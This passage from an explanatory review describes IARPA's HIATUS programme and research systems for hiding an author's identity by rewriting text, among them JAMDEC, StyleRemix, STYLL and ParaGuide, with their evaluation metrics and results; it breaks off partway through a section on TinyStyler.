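# Hiding an author's identity: the text-rewriting research funded by IARPA's HIATUS programme

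## What HIATUS asked for and how hiding an author is measured

Authorship obfuscation means rewriting a text so that nobody can identify its author from it, while keeping its meaning. Its counterpart, authorship attribution, means picking a text's author from a set of candidates. Both depend on people writing differently even when they say the same thing. One person types "is not", another types "isn't", and a third rarely writes a sentence shorter than forty words. *Author Obfuscation Using Generalised Differential Privacy* (2018) sorts the clues into stylistic ones (average word length, average sentence length, how often particular words appear), counts of every word in the text, and counts of short runs of characters. These habits can often identify an author in combination, though few would do so alone.

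In late 2022, the US government began funding work on both problems through a programme called HIATUS (Human Interpretable Attribution of Text using Underlying Structure). The programme is run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It has funded at least five published rewriting systems: JAMDEC and StyleRemix from the University of Washington, ParaGuide and TinyStyler from Columbia University and the University of Pennsylvania, and Keep It Private from the University of Maryland.

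An intelligence agency has obvious uses for attribution. IARPA's *HIATUS* (2022), an article on the programme's launch, mentions malicious information campaigns, illegal activity and counterintelligence. It also mentions people who would face retribution if a hostile party traced their writing back to them. The article gives no examples, but a whistleblower or dissident who posts under a pseudonym would fit, because their writing style could still identify them.

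That risk no longer depends on specialist software. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave current language models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had ever been public. It also identified the username for 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. Accuracy depended on how much of the author's writing was in the model's training data, so the result applies mainly to people who have already published a lot online.

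### The programme and its contest

In the call for proposals, IARPA's *Human Interpretable Attribution of Text using Underlying Structure (HIATUS) Program* (2022), the agency required every team to build three pieces of software. An encoder had to place texts by the same author near one another, whatever their topic or genre. An attribution system had to use the encoder to find an author's texts in a large collection. A privacy system had to change whatever gave the author away and leave fluency and meaning alone. ("Authorship privacy" is IARPA's name for obfuscation.)

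The attribution and privacy tools also had to explain their output in terms that a person can check. IARPA complained that the strongest attribution systems, which use neural language models, are too complex for anyone to audit. Older statistical methods are easier to interpret, but they need a lot of writing from each author and limit in advance which features they can use. Highlighting the words that most influenced a model would not be enough, because a highlighted phrase does not show which feature of grammar or structure mattered. The explanations had to serve analysts with no linguistic training as well as experts. IARPA told prospective bidders in January 2022 that a privacy tool's explanation should let the user check that a document is thoroughly clean.

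Unusually, the programme tests privacy systems and attribution systems against each other. Each team submits its software to independent testers from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security. The testers run one team's privacy system on a set of texts, then run the other teams' attribution systems on the rewritten texts. The teams do not see the evaluation data beforehand, according to IARPA's *Industry Questions and Government Responses* (2022).

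They do get a smaller development set. For the first phase, IARPA (2024) describes 855 English texts that recruited volunteers wrote for the programme and 37,102 background texts from the web, in five genres: board game reviews, instructions, citizen journalism, and forum posts on literature and on science. The commissioned texts matter because their authorship is certain. In a test, a system receives some of a volunteer's texts as the query and must find others by the same person among texts by strangers. In the harder version, the hidden texts come from a different genre, so the system might have to match someone's board game review to the same person's article or forum post. This guards against a common weakness in this research, where a program seems to recognise an author but is actually matching texts by subject.

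Later phases added languages and shortened the texts. The table combines the development data described in IARPA (2025) with the privacy targets from the 2022 call, which IARPA reserved the right to change.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 21 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Languages of the new texts | English | English, Russian | English, Arabic, Chinese |
| Length of the English texts | 350 words or more | 100–350 words | 20–100 words |
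| Target cut in rivals' attribution performance | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Human effort allowed, as a share of a baseline | 50% | 25% | 10% |

In December 2025, well into the last phase, IARPA had still not collected the commissioned Arabic texts for the development set.

IARPA scores an attribution system by its true accept rate, the share of an author's texts that it correctly accepts as theirs, at a fixed false accept rate, the share of other people's texts that it wrongly accepts. For long texts in phase 1, the attribution target was 85% true accepts at 10% false accepts. A privacy system that cut that true accept rate by a fifth would bring it down to 68%. The phase 3 target for long texts was 90% true accepts at only 1% false accepts, and a cut of 70% would leave 27%. So if an attribution system just met its target, a privacy system could reach the hardest goal in the programme and more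 than a quarter of an author's texts would still be correctly matched to them. That would be a large technical advance, but it would offer little reassurance to someone in danger.

IARPA added a condition that most academic tests leave out. After rewriting, five texts by one person should still look like the work of a single person, but not the original author. When asked whether a system could make everybody sound like the same anonymous author, the agency said that rewrites of different authors' texts must remain distinct.

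IARPA's *HIATUS*, the programme's web page, gives a total duration of 45 months, up from 42 in the call, with the first phase extended from 18 months to 21. The programme would therefore end around the middle of 2026. ODNI's *IARPA Kicks off Research Into Linguistic Fingerprint Technology* (2022) announced six lead organisations: Charles River Analytics, Leidos, Raytheon BBN, SRI International, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. IARPA's *HIATUS* (2024), a fact sheet from March of that year, still listed all six, but by January 2026 the web page listed only Raytheon BBN, Pennsylvania and Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. The page gives no reason, though the call had made the later phases optional and dependent on performance in the first.

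A search for later news found no closing report or scores from the privacy evaluation, though some of this may be public. *Experiments*, an undated page from the US General Services Administration, reports that IARPA has passed some HIATUS software and data to several government agencies.

### How the papers connect to the programme

Contract numbers in the papers' acknowledgements link the five rewriting systems to HIATUS. *JAMDEC* (2024) and the StyleRemix paper credit IARPA contract 2022-22072200003 without naming the programme, but *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026), a paper on attribution, identifies the same number as a HIATUS contract. The ParaGuide and TinyStyler papers name HIATUS contract 2022-22072200005, and *Keep It Private* (2024) names 2022-22072200006.

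None of these acknowledgements names the organisation that led the work under each contract, but other papers offer hints. *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026), by Sung, Li and colleagues at RTX BBN Technologies, cites the contract ending in 003. *Real or Fake Text* (2022), from a University of Pennsylvania group, cites the one ending in 005. *CAVE* (2024) cites the one ending in 006 and thanks colleagues at two University of Southern California laboratories. These are the three organisations that remained on IARPA's list, so it is a fairly safe guess that each led the work under the corresponding contract.

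An acknowledgement of funding is also not evidence that IARPA's testers ran a particular system. The researchers ran the experiments in the published papers themselves, using data and attribution models they chose.

### Turning style into numbers

Two more tasks come up throughout this research. Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts, or two sets of texts, have the same author. Style transfer means rewriting a text into a chosen target style, such as formal prose or another person's writing, while keeping its meaning. Style transfer can serve as obfuscation, since a text that reads like somebody else's is harder to trace to its author.

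Much of the work on all these tasks relies on authorship embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from one or more texts, and the model learns to produce lists that are close together when the author is the same. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose Ana's known posts give (1, 0), Ben's give (0, 1), and an unsigned post gives (0.96, 0.28). A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Each list here, treated as a vector, has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two lists is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The unsigned post scores 0.96 × 1 + 0.28 × 0 = 0.96 against Ana and 0.28 against Ben. An attribution system therefore picks Ana, and a verification system with a threshold of, say, 0.7 accepts that she wrote the post.

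Now Ana runs the post through a rewriting system, and the new version's embedding is (0.6, 0.8). It scores 0.6 against her and 0.8 against Ben, so attribution picks Ben and verification rejects Ana as the author. But the rewrite may have changed the post's meaning, and a different embedding model might still place the post close to Ana's.

Two embeddings recur in the HIATUS papers. The first is Universal Authorship Representations, or UAR, which some papers call LUAR. Sung and colleagues describe it as a contrastive method that pulls texts by the same author together and pushes texts by different authors apart. It is meant to work across topics, but it still captures some content along with style. The second is the Style embedding of Wegmann and colleagues, who trained it to capture style and ignore topic. This difference affects how to interpret a paper's reported success. If a person always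 writes about the same football club, UAR may still link their texts even after a perfect change of style. Obfuscation shouldn't have to prevent this, since it is supposed to keep the meaning.

### Three tests of a rewrite

IARPA told bidders that a rewritten text must be safe, sound and "sensical", meaning it must defeat attribution, read as fluent and grammatical language, and keep the original's meaning. Academic papers test much the same qualities, nearly always with automatic scores.

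Concealment is the hardest to measure. One common measure is the drop rate, which is how much less accurate an attribution model is on the rewritten texts than on the originals. A fall from 80% to 40% can be reported as a drop of 40 percentage points or of one half. JAMDEC and StyleRemix calculate the rate differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The starting accuracy also matters, because a model that was right only 30% of the time has little accuracy to lose.

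With a large pool of candidates, researchers often use recall at 8 instead, which is how often the true author is among the eight candidates that an attribution system ranks highest. A lower score means the author is better hidden. Random guessing among 100 candidates would give a recall at 8 of 8%. HIATUS uses a similar measure, success at 8, which counts a query as a success if any of the top eight documents is by the same author. The cut-off is arbitrary. An author who drops from first place to ninth counts as hidden, even though an investigator could still check all nine candidates.

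Researchers usually check whether a rewrite keeps the original's meaning by having another model compare the two texts. Some models compute an embedding of each text's meaning and measure the distance between the embeddings. Others predict whether each text follows from the other. Either kind can miss a small change that matters a great deal to the writer, such as a lost "not" or a softened accusation.

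Researchers often measure language quality with a grammaticality score from a classifier trained on CoLA, a collection of English sentences that linguists have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. The classifier works reasonably well for edited prose but less well for online posts, because it can score a lower-case fragment with no full stop as an error even when it is natural on Reddit. A system may therefore gain points by making casual writing more formal, which can make a post stand out when its author wanted to blend in.

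The scores have to be read together, because a system can keep all of the meaning by returning the text unchanged, or hide the author by swapping in an unrelated paragraph. IARPA planned to assess fluency and meaning with both human judges and automatic scores, and to penalise systems that damaged either.

### The older methods

When IARPA briefed bidders in 2022, it described privacy technology as less developed than attribution. Newer papers still use several methods from that time as baselines.

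The simplest method uses rules to push a text towards average style. *The Case for Being Average*, which JAMDEC cites, is the best-known example. A program measures features such as sentence length and punctuation, compares them with the average over many writers, and edits the text to bring them closer, for instance by splitting long sentences or expanding "isn't" to "is not". The edits are easy to follow, but taken far enough, the method would make everybody sound alike, which IARPA told its bidders to avoid.

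Round-trip translation takes a text from English into another language and back. The translation system replaces some of the author's phrasing with its own, and no one has to decide beforehand which habits to remove. But the method doesn't target the features that identify the author, so it removes them only by chance, and each translation can introduce mistakes.

Mutant-X, which Asad Mahmood and colleagues published in 2019, aims to mislead an attribution model. It uses a genetic algorithm, which makes many copies of a text with individual words replaced by similar ones, keeps the copies that best mislead the model while staying close to the original meaning, and alters those again. This requires an attribution model to test the copies against, and a writer seldom knows which one an adversary will use. Replacing single words also leaves the order and structure of the sentences largely unchanged.

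## JAMDEC and StyleRemix: moving a text away from its author's style

The JAMDEC and StyleRemix papers, both from 2024, share a first author, Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington. JAMDEC generates many new versions of each sentence and keeps one that passes checks on meaning and grammar. StyleRemix measures how a writer differs from others and rewrites the text to reduce those differences. Neither system tries to imitate another writer. Both use language models that are small and old by today's standards.

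### How JAMDEC rewrites a sentence

The researchers wanted a tool that people could run themselves, because sending a sensitive text to a commercial chatbot is itself a privacy risk. They chose GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It is too weak to paraphrase well on request, so JAMDEC constrains its output. The process has three steps and needs no other writing by the author.

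The first step picks keywords that the new sentence should contain. One method, KeyBERT, uses embeddings to find the words closest in meaning to the text as a whole. The other two use probability: GPT-2 estimates how likely each word is given the words before it, and T5 estimates how likely each word is to fill a gap in the sentence. JAMDEC keeps the words that score below 0.5, since a model would seldom produce them without being made to. In an example from *JAMDEC*, a sentence about the time the body needs to move calcium to a fracture, GPT-2's keywords were "stated", "needs", "of", "transfer" and "calcium", and none of the three methods picked "fracture".

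In the second step, GPT2-XL writes candidate sentences, with the preceding sentences as context. It uses beam search, which extends many partial sentences word by word and keeps the best at each stage. The number it keeps is the beam width, 50 in the main experiments. JAMDEC makes two changes to the usual procedure:

- It groups partial sentences by how many keywords they already contain and keeps some from each group. Otherwise, more probable sentences without the keywords would crowd them out.
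- It penalises words that other partial sentences have just used, because ordinary beam search tends to produce near-copies. In tests on essays, this penalty raised the share of sentences with at least one usable candidate from 16–18% to about 50%.

The third step filters the candidates. One model estimates the probability of entailment, meaning that one text follows logically from the other, and a second scores grammaticality. The thresholds for both scores were low, at 0.3 for essays and 0.1 for blog posts. If no candidate passes, JAMDEC keeps the original sentence, which happened for 40–48% of sentences. A variant called JAMDEC + Stylo tries swapping synonyms into those sentences, which cut the unchanged share to 20–29%.

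In one example from the paper, a sentence passed the filters even though its meaning had changed. The original warns that "an ex holding a grudge" can do great damage in a short time. In JAMDEC's version, the ex resents "the person who caused him lot of damage". The words "grudge", "damage" and "short" survive, but the short time has become "short sighted" and the ex is now the one who was harmed. The next sentence, about opening accounts in the victim's name, kept nearly all its original wording. The researchers acknowledge that invented content sometimes gets past the filters, and warn that the grammar filter may favour standard English, "correcting" dialects such as African American English.

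### What JAMDEC's tests found

The researchers used two collections. The first, AMT, contains scholarly passages of about 500 words that people wrote through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The second contains diary-style blog posts. The number in each test's name is the number of candidate authors.

Two attribution models, ENS and BertAA, predicted who wrote each text. ENS combines the votes of ten classifiers that use features such as word length and function words (grammatical words such as "if" and "would"). BertAA is a neural language model fine-tuned to recognise the authors. JAMDEC's drop rate is the fall in a model's accuracy after rewriting, in percentage points. Subtracting it from the original accuracy gives the share of rewritten texts that the model still attributed correctly.

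| Test | Texts | ENS accuracy, before → after | BertAA accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMT-3 | 27 | 93% → 82% | 93% → 89% |
| AMT-5 | 30 | 93% → 83% | 87% → 73% |
| AMT-10 | 49 | 82% → 38% | 57% → 60% |
| BLOG-5 | 72 | 93% → 90% | 98% → 69% |
| BLOG-10 | 150 | 84% → 61% | 95% → 63% |

These tests are small. In AMT-3, each text accounts for about 4 percentage points, so JAMDEC hid the author of three texts from ENS and one from BertAA. The researchers also used AMT-3 and BLOG-5 to choose the filter thresholds, which may make the results on those two sets look better than they should.

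A bigger problem is that JAMDEC's effect varied between the models. On AMT-10, it more than halved the accuracy of ENS, but BertAA was slightly more accurate on the rewrites than on the originals. On BLOG-5, BertAA lost accuracy and ENS hardly changed. A writer who doesn't know which model an adversary will use therefore can't rely much on either result.

GPT-3.5, which has more than 100 times as many parameters as JAMDEC, hid authors' styles better. The researchers asked it to rewrite each text to obscure the author's style, and tested it only on AMT-3 because of the cost. Its drop rate was 23 points with ENS, against JAMDEC's 11, and 9 to 13 points with BertAA, against JAMDEC's 4. JAMDEC scored higher on grammaticality (0.85 against 0.76–0.80), and the two were close on entailment. Crowd workers also rated 102 short passages, with one worker per passage. They rated JAMDEC above GPT-3.5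 for grammar and fluency but marked it relatively poorly for adding content. The researchers put this down mainly to JAMDEC borrowing details from earlier sentences that the workers hadn't seen.

### Why the overall score misleads

The paper ranks the methods by a task score, the unweighted mean of drop rate, entailment and grammaticality. On AMT-10 with BertAA, JAMDEC's score was

(−0.03 + 0.79 + 0.78) / 3 = 0.51.

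That beat every older method in the comparison, although JAMDEC had hidden nothing from BertAA.

Returning the text unchanged could have scored higher than JAMDEC. Its drop rate would be 0 and its entailment close to 1, because a text entails itself. If its grammaticality were also 0.78, the mean would be (0 + 1 + 0.78) / 3 = 0.59. Any grammaticality above about 0.54 would give a higher mean than JAMDEC's.

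The paper's own experiments show a similar effect. When the researchers cut the beam width from 50 to 20 on AMT-3, far more sentences kept their original wording, yet the task score with ENS rose from 0.57 to 0.59.

### How StyleRemix chooses what to change

JAMDEC treats every author alike. In *StyleRemix*, Fisher, Hallinan and colleagues (2024) argued that a rewrite should depend on what is distinctive about the writer's style. A method that makes all prose more polished may disguise a casual blogger but will do little to hide someone who already writes formally.

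StyleRemix describes style along seven axes: sentence length, use of function words, school grade level, formality, sarcasm, active or passive voice, and type of writing. The first six axes have two directions each, and type of writing has four (persuasive, descriptive, narrative and expository), for a total of 16.

To teach a model these directions, the researchers took 1,500 paragraphs from Wikipedia, books, plays and blogs, and had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite each one in all 16. They released the resulting 24,000 rewrites as a dataset called DiSC. Most directions were clear in the rewrites. For example, language specialists who checked a sample could tell more sarcastic from less sarcastic versions 97.7% of the time. But sentences in the "shorter" rewrites were only slightly shorter, averaging 18.2 words against 18.9 in the originals.

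The researchers then trained one adapter for each direction on Llama-3 8B, which anyone can download. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour without retraining the original weights. For an original weight matrix W₀, the adapter supplies two much thinner matrices, B and A, and the model uses W₀ + BA in place of W₀. Each adapter has 13 million weights, about 0.16% of the full model, and took about two hours to train.

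To disguise a particular author, StyleRemix scores the author's texts on every axis and subtracts the average for a group of authors in the same domain. It picks the axes with the largest differences, whatever their sign, and selects adapters that push the text back towards the average. An author who scores low on formality, for example, gets the "more formal" adapter. The strength of each adapter depends on how many standard deviations the author is from the average:

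| Distance from the average | Adapter weight |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 standard deviation | 0.7 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 |
| 2 to 3 | 1.2 |
| More than 3 | 1.5 |

For Donald Trump's speeches, the top three axes were grade level, length and sarcasm, each with a weight of 0.9. The average here covered only Trump, Barack Obama and George W. Bush, so a different comparison group could have led to different edits. Users can also set the axes and weights by hand. Either way, they can see which features the system changed and how strongly, which partly provides the explanations IARPA wanted. They can't see from this whether other identifying habits remain.

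The researchers tried three ways of combining adapters. The sequential version rewrites the text with one adapter, then passes the result to the next. This shows what each adapter did, but it is slower and the order affects the result. Merging adds all the adapters to the model at once, so that it runs with W₀ + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂ and so on, where each w is an adapter's weight. The third version, LoraHub+, also merges the adapters but first adjusts their weights by trial on a few sample texts, using the style measures and a fluency score.

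### Results on four kinds of writing

For testing, the researchers assembled AuthorMix, a dataset of more than 30,000 paragraphs by 14 authors. It contains speeches by the three presidents, novels by Ernest Hemingway, F. Scott Fitzgerald and Virginia Woolf, scholarly passages by three AMT authors, and posts by five bloggers. Most paragraphs have two to five sentences. The dataset is unrelated to *AuthorMix* (2026), a paper about a style transfer method with the same name.

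StyleRemix's drop rate is the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. The overall score multiplies the drop rate by grammaticality and by the similarity of the two texts' meaning embeddings. For merged adapters on speeches, this gives

0.412 × 0.665 × 0.773 = 0.212.

An unchanged text scores zero on this measure, which fixes the flaw in JAMDEC's mean. The next table shows the StyleRemix version with the highest product in each domain, which was merging for speeches and LoraHub+ for the other domains. The last column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the classifier's average accuracy on original texts by one minus the drop rate.

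| Domain | Drop rate | Grammaticality | Similarity | Product | Best rival's product | Authors still correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 41.2% | 0.665 | 0.773 | 0.212 | 0.144 | 53% |
| Novels | 35.6% | 0.635 | 0.729 | 0.165 | 0.089 | 62% |
| Scholarly | 11.5% | 0.447 | 0.688 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 89% |
| Blogs | 42.0% | 0.653 | 0.742 | 0.204 | 0.154 | 54% |

StyleRemix beat the other methods in all four domains, but the classifier still identified the right author more than half the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time with three authors and 20% with five. The classifier's results are for single paragraphs, and an investigator with a whole speech could probably identify the speaker more easily by combining the predictions for all its paragraphs.

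The result on scholarly texts is by far the weakest, possibly because of their topics. According to the JAMDEC paper, each AMT author wrote about a single subject, such as identity theft or Portuguese slavery in Africa. The classifier attributed every original scholarly text correctly, but it may have relied more on subject than on style. If so, no rewrite that kept the meaning could have hidden the author.

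The results again depended on the attribution model. When Fisher and colleagues repeated the test with the UAR embedding, the drop rate for merged adapters on speeches fell from 41.2% to 23.9%. On blogs, the best StyleRemix version reached only 16.2%. They conclude that StyleRemix still had the best overall score everywhere, but in their figures for blogs, an ordinary paraphrasing model scored slightly higher, at 0.080 against 0.077.

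The main results use at most four adapters, and adding more had uneven effects. On speeches, the drop rate fell from 42.3% to 13.6% with five adapters, then rose to 47.4% with six. On novels, seven adapters gave the highest product of any setting, 0.218, with a drop rate of 83.7%. But similarity had fallen to 0.516 and grammaticality to 0.504, so a system can also raise its product score by damaging the text.

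Human raters preferred StyleRemix by a small margin. Three crowd workers compared each original with its rewrite, using 20 texts per author. StyleRemix scored 83.0% for changing the style, the highest of the systems they rated, and 69.9% on a combined score, against 66.3% for Llama-3 8B without adapters. The workers judged whether two texts looked different, which is easier than identifying who wrote one of them.

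The comparison with ordinary language models also gave StyleRemix an advantage, because the researchers told those models only to "rewrite" each paragraph and didn't mention hiding the author. Llama-3 70B's drop rates were low, but they might have been higher with a better instruction.

The rewrites can also be conspicuous. StyleRemix changed one blogger's "surprised, but not complaining lol" to "my responses remain devoid of significant complaint", which few people would write on a personal blog. The researchers also note that they tested only English and that a new language would need its own training data and adapters.

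### The retest of JAMDEC

Fisher and colleagues also ran JAMDEC on AuthorMix. To save time, they used a beam width of 10 instead of 50 and only the probability-based keywords.

On blogs, JAMDEC's drop rate was 56.4%, the highest of any system in the main comparison and well above StyleRemix's 42.0%. But its similarity score was only 0.451, so the loss of content may account for much of the concealment. On speeches, its drop rate was 29.2% and its similarity score was 0.564.

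In the sample outputs, JAMDEC returned one Trump passage and one blog post word for word, but it turned a short closing blessing from an Obama speech into a long passage about a new era in human history that included a quotation from President Kennedy about going to the moon. The narrow beam may have contributed to these results, since it leaves fewer candidates to choose from, but Fisher and colleagues did not run the original settings for comparison.

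### Later tests, 2025 and 2026

*Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (Nguyen, Hu and Le, 2025) tested four commercial models on the AuthorMix speeches, along with essays and posts from the question-and-answer site Quora. OpenAI's o3-mini was the best both at disguising authors and at verifying authorship, where it was 89% accurate. When the researchers alternated disguise with imitation over several rounds, the imitation gradually restored parts of the author's original style.

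In *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retested both Washington systems on emails by seven employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. They measured attribution by F1, which combines the share of a classifier's identifications that are right with the share of each author's texts that it finds. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give 0.143.

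| Version of the emails | F1, word-frequency classifier | F1, neural classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.825 | 0.691 |
| JAMDEC | 0.816 | 0.696 |
| StyleRemix, same target style for everyone | 0.737 | 0.664 |
| StyleRemix, separate target for each author | 0.970 | 0.845 |

JAMDEC made almost no difference, and the personalised form of StyleRemix made the authors easier to identify. Liu and colleagues explain that steering each author's writing towards a different target gives each author a new signature. They seem to have trained their classifiers on rewritten emails, whereas the main tests in 2024 used classifiers trained only on originals. Training on rewritten text is a realistic threat, since an adversary with the same software could run it on each suspect's known writing and learn what the results look like. The retest has its own bias, because Liu and colleagues were promoting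 a rival method, which scored 0.221 with the word-frequency classifier. It also measured only attribution, not how well each system kept the emails' meaning.

*I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea behind StyleRemix more directly. A small language model describes an author's style from five samples, then rewrites the author's texts to suppress that style. On posts by ten bloggers, this reduced attribution F1 from 0.66 to 0.26. The paper does not compare the method with JAMDEC or StyleRemix, but it does test leaving out the description and simply asking for a neutral style. F1 was then 0.24 on the blogs, slightly better concealment than with the full method, and 0.23 on a set of online reviews, where the full method reached 0.21. Asking for a paraphrase, with no mention of style, left F1 at 0.37 on the blogs. In these tests, asking the model to neutralise the style made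 much more difference than describing the author's style to it.

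## Low-resource style transfer, ParaGuide and TinyStyler: borrowing another writer's style

Ana can also hide by imitating another writer, such as Ben. If she used his style for every post, she would have the consistent new voice that IARPA asked for.

Nobody has a collection of Ana's posts as Ben would have written them, so a model can't learn the conversion directly. Most systems get around this with an approach from STRAP, which Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues published in 2020. A paraphrasing model first rewrites Ben's posts in neutral wording. A second model is then trained on the neutral versions paired with the originals, and learns to turn neutral text into Ben's style. To convert one of Ana's posts, the system paraphrases it and gives the result to the second model.

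But STRAP needs far more of Ben's writing than most people have published. Its smallest training set had about 290,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

### Imitation from 16 posts

In *Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer*, Patel, Andrews and Callison-Burch (2022) asked whether a system could imitate the writing style of ordinary people from only 16 Reddit posts each, or about 500 tokens. "Low-resource" refers to how little text by the target author is available. They suggested that such a tool could shield political dissidents from attribution software. Their preprint doesn't list a funder, so the work may not belong to HIATUS, but two of the three authors also worked on ParaGuide and TinyStyler.

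Their method, STYLL, needs no training. It relies on three prompts to a language model:

1. Paraphrase the posts of both writers in a neutral style.
2. List adjectives that describe the target author's writing, such as "clear, concise, persuasive, intelligent".
3. Rewrite the source author's neutral text so that it has more of those qualities. The prompt includes the target's 16 posts, each next to its neutral version, as examples.

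The first step can lose the original meaning. In one example, "Eh, that Nissa looks pretty competitive" became "Nissa seems to be a very competitive person." Nissa is a character in the card game Magic: The Gathering, so the post was probably about the strength of a card. The third step works only from the paraphrase, so it can't correct the mistake. It can also copy a habit too literally. One target author often cited sources with links, and STYLL added an invented link to the rewritten post.

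To test STYLL, Patel and colleagues built three sets of Reddit users. They chose users for the Random set by chance. Everyone in the Single set wrote on the same college football forum, so topic did little to distinguish them. In the Diverse set, each user's posts came from at least 13 forums. Each set had 15 source authors and 15 target authors, and STYLL rewrote every source author's posts in the style of every target author. That made 225 pairs and 3,600 rewritten posts per set.

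### Four scores for an imitation

Patel and colleagues also proposed four measures that later papers adopted. Away and Towards use distances between UAR embeddings, with one embedding for each author's 16 posts and one for the 16 rewrites. If d(a, b) is the distance between two embeddings, then

Away = d(source, rewrite) / d(source, target), with a maximum of 1

Towards = (d(source, target) − d(rewrite, target)) / d(source, target), with a minimum of 0.

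Away shows how far the rewrites have moved from the original author, and Towards shows how much of the gap to the target they have closed. Sim measures meaning. A model estimates how far the original and the rewrite imply each other, and the scale runs from 0, for an unrelated post by the target author, to 1, for an unchanged text. Joint combines the three:

Joint = √(√(Away × Towards) × Sim).

Suppose the two authors are 0.40 apart, and the rewrites are 0.30 from the source and 0.34 from the target. Away is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, but Towards is only (0.40 − 0.34) / 0.40 = 0.15. The rewrites have moved far from the source author's style but only slightly closer to the target's. With a Sim of 0.60, Joint is about 0.45, which is typical of the better systems.

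A person who wants to hide mainly needs a high Away and a high Sim. A low Towards score means the imitation is poor, but a poor imitation may still conceal the original author. Joint is therefore a better measure of imitation than of concealment.

### The search among 111,396 authors

Patel and colleagues then tested concealment directly by using UAR to search for the source authors among 111,396 Reddit users, first with the original posts and then with the rewrites. The ranges in the table cover two versions of STYLL, which use GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM, each with about 7 billion parameters. The last column gives the source author's average rank when the search used the target author's own posts, which contain nothing by the source author.

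| Set | Recall at 8, originals | Recall at 8, rewrites | Mean rank, originals | Mean rank, rewrites | Mean rank, target's posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.73 | 0.00–0.07 | 12 | 8,914–14,000 | 54,454 |
| Single | 0.53 | 0.00–0.02 | 46 | 5,816–9,265 | 12,212 |
| Diverse | 0.40 | 0.04–0.06 | 2,570 | 22,419–30,989 | 53,933 |

With only 15 source authors per set, a recall of 0.73 means that UAR ranked the correct match in its top eight for 11 of them. After rewriting, it almost never ranked the correct match that high. STYLL hid these authors well from an investigator who checks only the first few names in a very large pool.

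UAR's mean ranks show that some signal survived. By chance, the source author would have ranked about 55,700th on average. In the Random set, the average was between 8,914 and 14,000, within the top 8–13% of the list. If that proportion held for a list of 100 suspects, the true author would rank roughly 8th to 13th on average.

Some of the surviving signal is probably topic, which UAR also captures. The Single set supports this, because its source authors ranked fairly high even for other people's football posts. Their average rank of 12,212 is therefore a fairer baseline than 55,700. Against that baseline, the rewrites revealed less about who wrote the originals than they did in the other two sets.

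### ParaGuide: steering a paraphrase towards a style

STYLL relies on a language model to pick up a style from examples in a prompt. *ParaGuide* (Horvitz, Patel and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an authorship embedding to steer the text while a model is writing it.

ParaGuide starts with a neutral paraphrase, then builds the new text with a diffusion model. Most language models write one word after another. A diffusion model starts with random noise in every position and refines the whole text over many steps, much as image generators do. To train it, the researchers took the embeddings of a text's words, E(w), and mixed in random noise ε:

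x_t = √a_t × E(w) + √(1 − a_t) × ε.

The value a_t falls from 1 to 0 as the step number t rises, so x_t goes from the clean text to pure noise. The model learned to recover the original words from x_t and the paraphrase. To write a new text, it reverses the noising process. At each step it scores every possible word for every position, picks likely words, turns them back into embeddings and adds a smaller amount of noise.

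The steering happens just before the model picks the words. ParaGuide computes how far the draft is from the target author's texts in the Style embedding. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how each word's score affects that distance, and adjusts the scores to reduce it:

new scores = old scores − λ × gradient.

The setting λ (lambda) controls the strength of the push. ParaGuide keeps the push weak at first, when the draft is still incoherent, and again at the end, when large changes would damage the grammar. ParaGuide can target a new author using some sample texts, without retraining.

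The researchers tested ParaGuide on short emails from Enron. They set aside 110 senders, with a median of 23 emails each, and rewrote emails from each in the styles of five others. The main score was the share of rewrites that were closer to the target author than to the original author.

| System | Closer to target, Style embedding | Closer to target, UAR | Sim | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
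| Paraphrase only | 42% | 26% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 54% | 48% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| ParaGuide, λ = 200 | 50% | 29% | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| ParaGuide, λ = 2,500 | 74% | 36% | 0.42 | 0.64 |

At the strongest setting, ParaGuide beat ChatGPT-3.5 by 20 percentage points in the Style embedding, but ParaGuide steers with that embedding, so the comparison favours it. In UAR, which it doesn't use for steering, it lost by 12 points. Topic may lower every UAR score, but it can't explain why ChatGPT-3.5 did better on the same emails. ParaGuide's gains seem to come partly from fitting one model of style. Even at the strongest setting, nearly two-thirds of its rewrites were at least as close in UAR to the original author as to the target.

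Raising λ also makes ParaGuide preserve less of the original meaning. In a separate test of making informal emails more formal, it rewrote "need defn of above", presumably a request for a definition, as "Requires defin of above" with λ at 200 and as "Defect above" with λ at 10,000. It also changed the name of a spreadsheet from "PJM.xls" to "JPM.xls" or "MQWM.Xls", depending on the setting. Such a change could be serious for someone passing on evidence.

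### TinyStyler: one small model for every style

ParaGuide is also slow, at nearly 18 seconds per text in one test. Its successor took less than half a second. Horvitz, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *TinyStyler*, went back to a model that writes word by word, with 800 million parameters, and gave it the target style as an embedding. They trained it in three stages:

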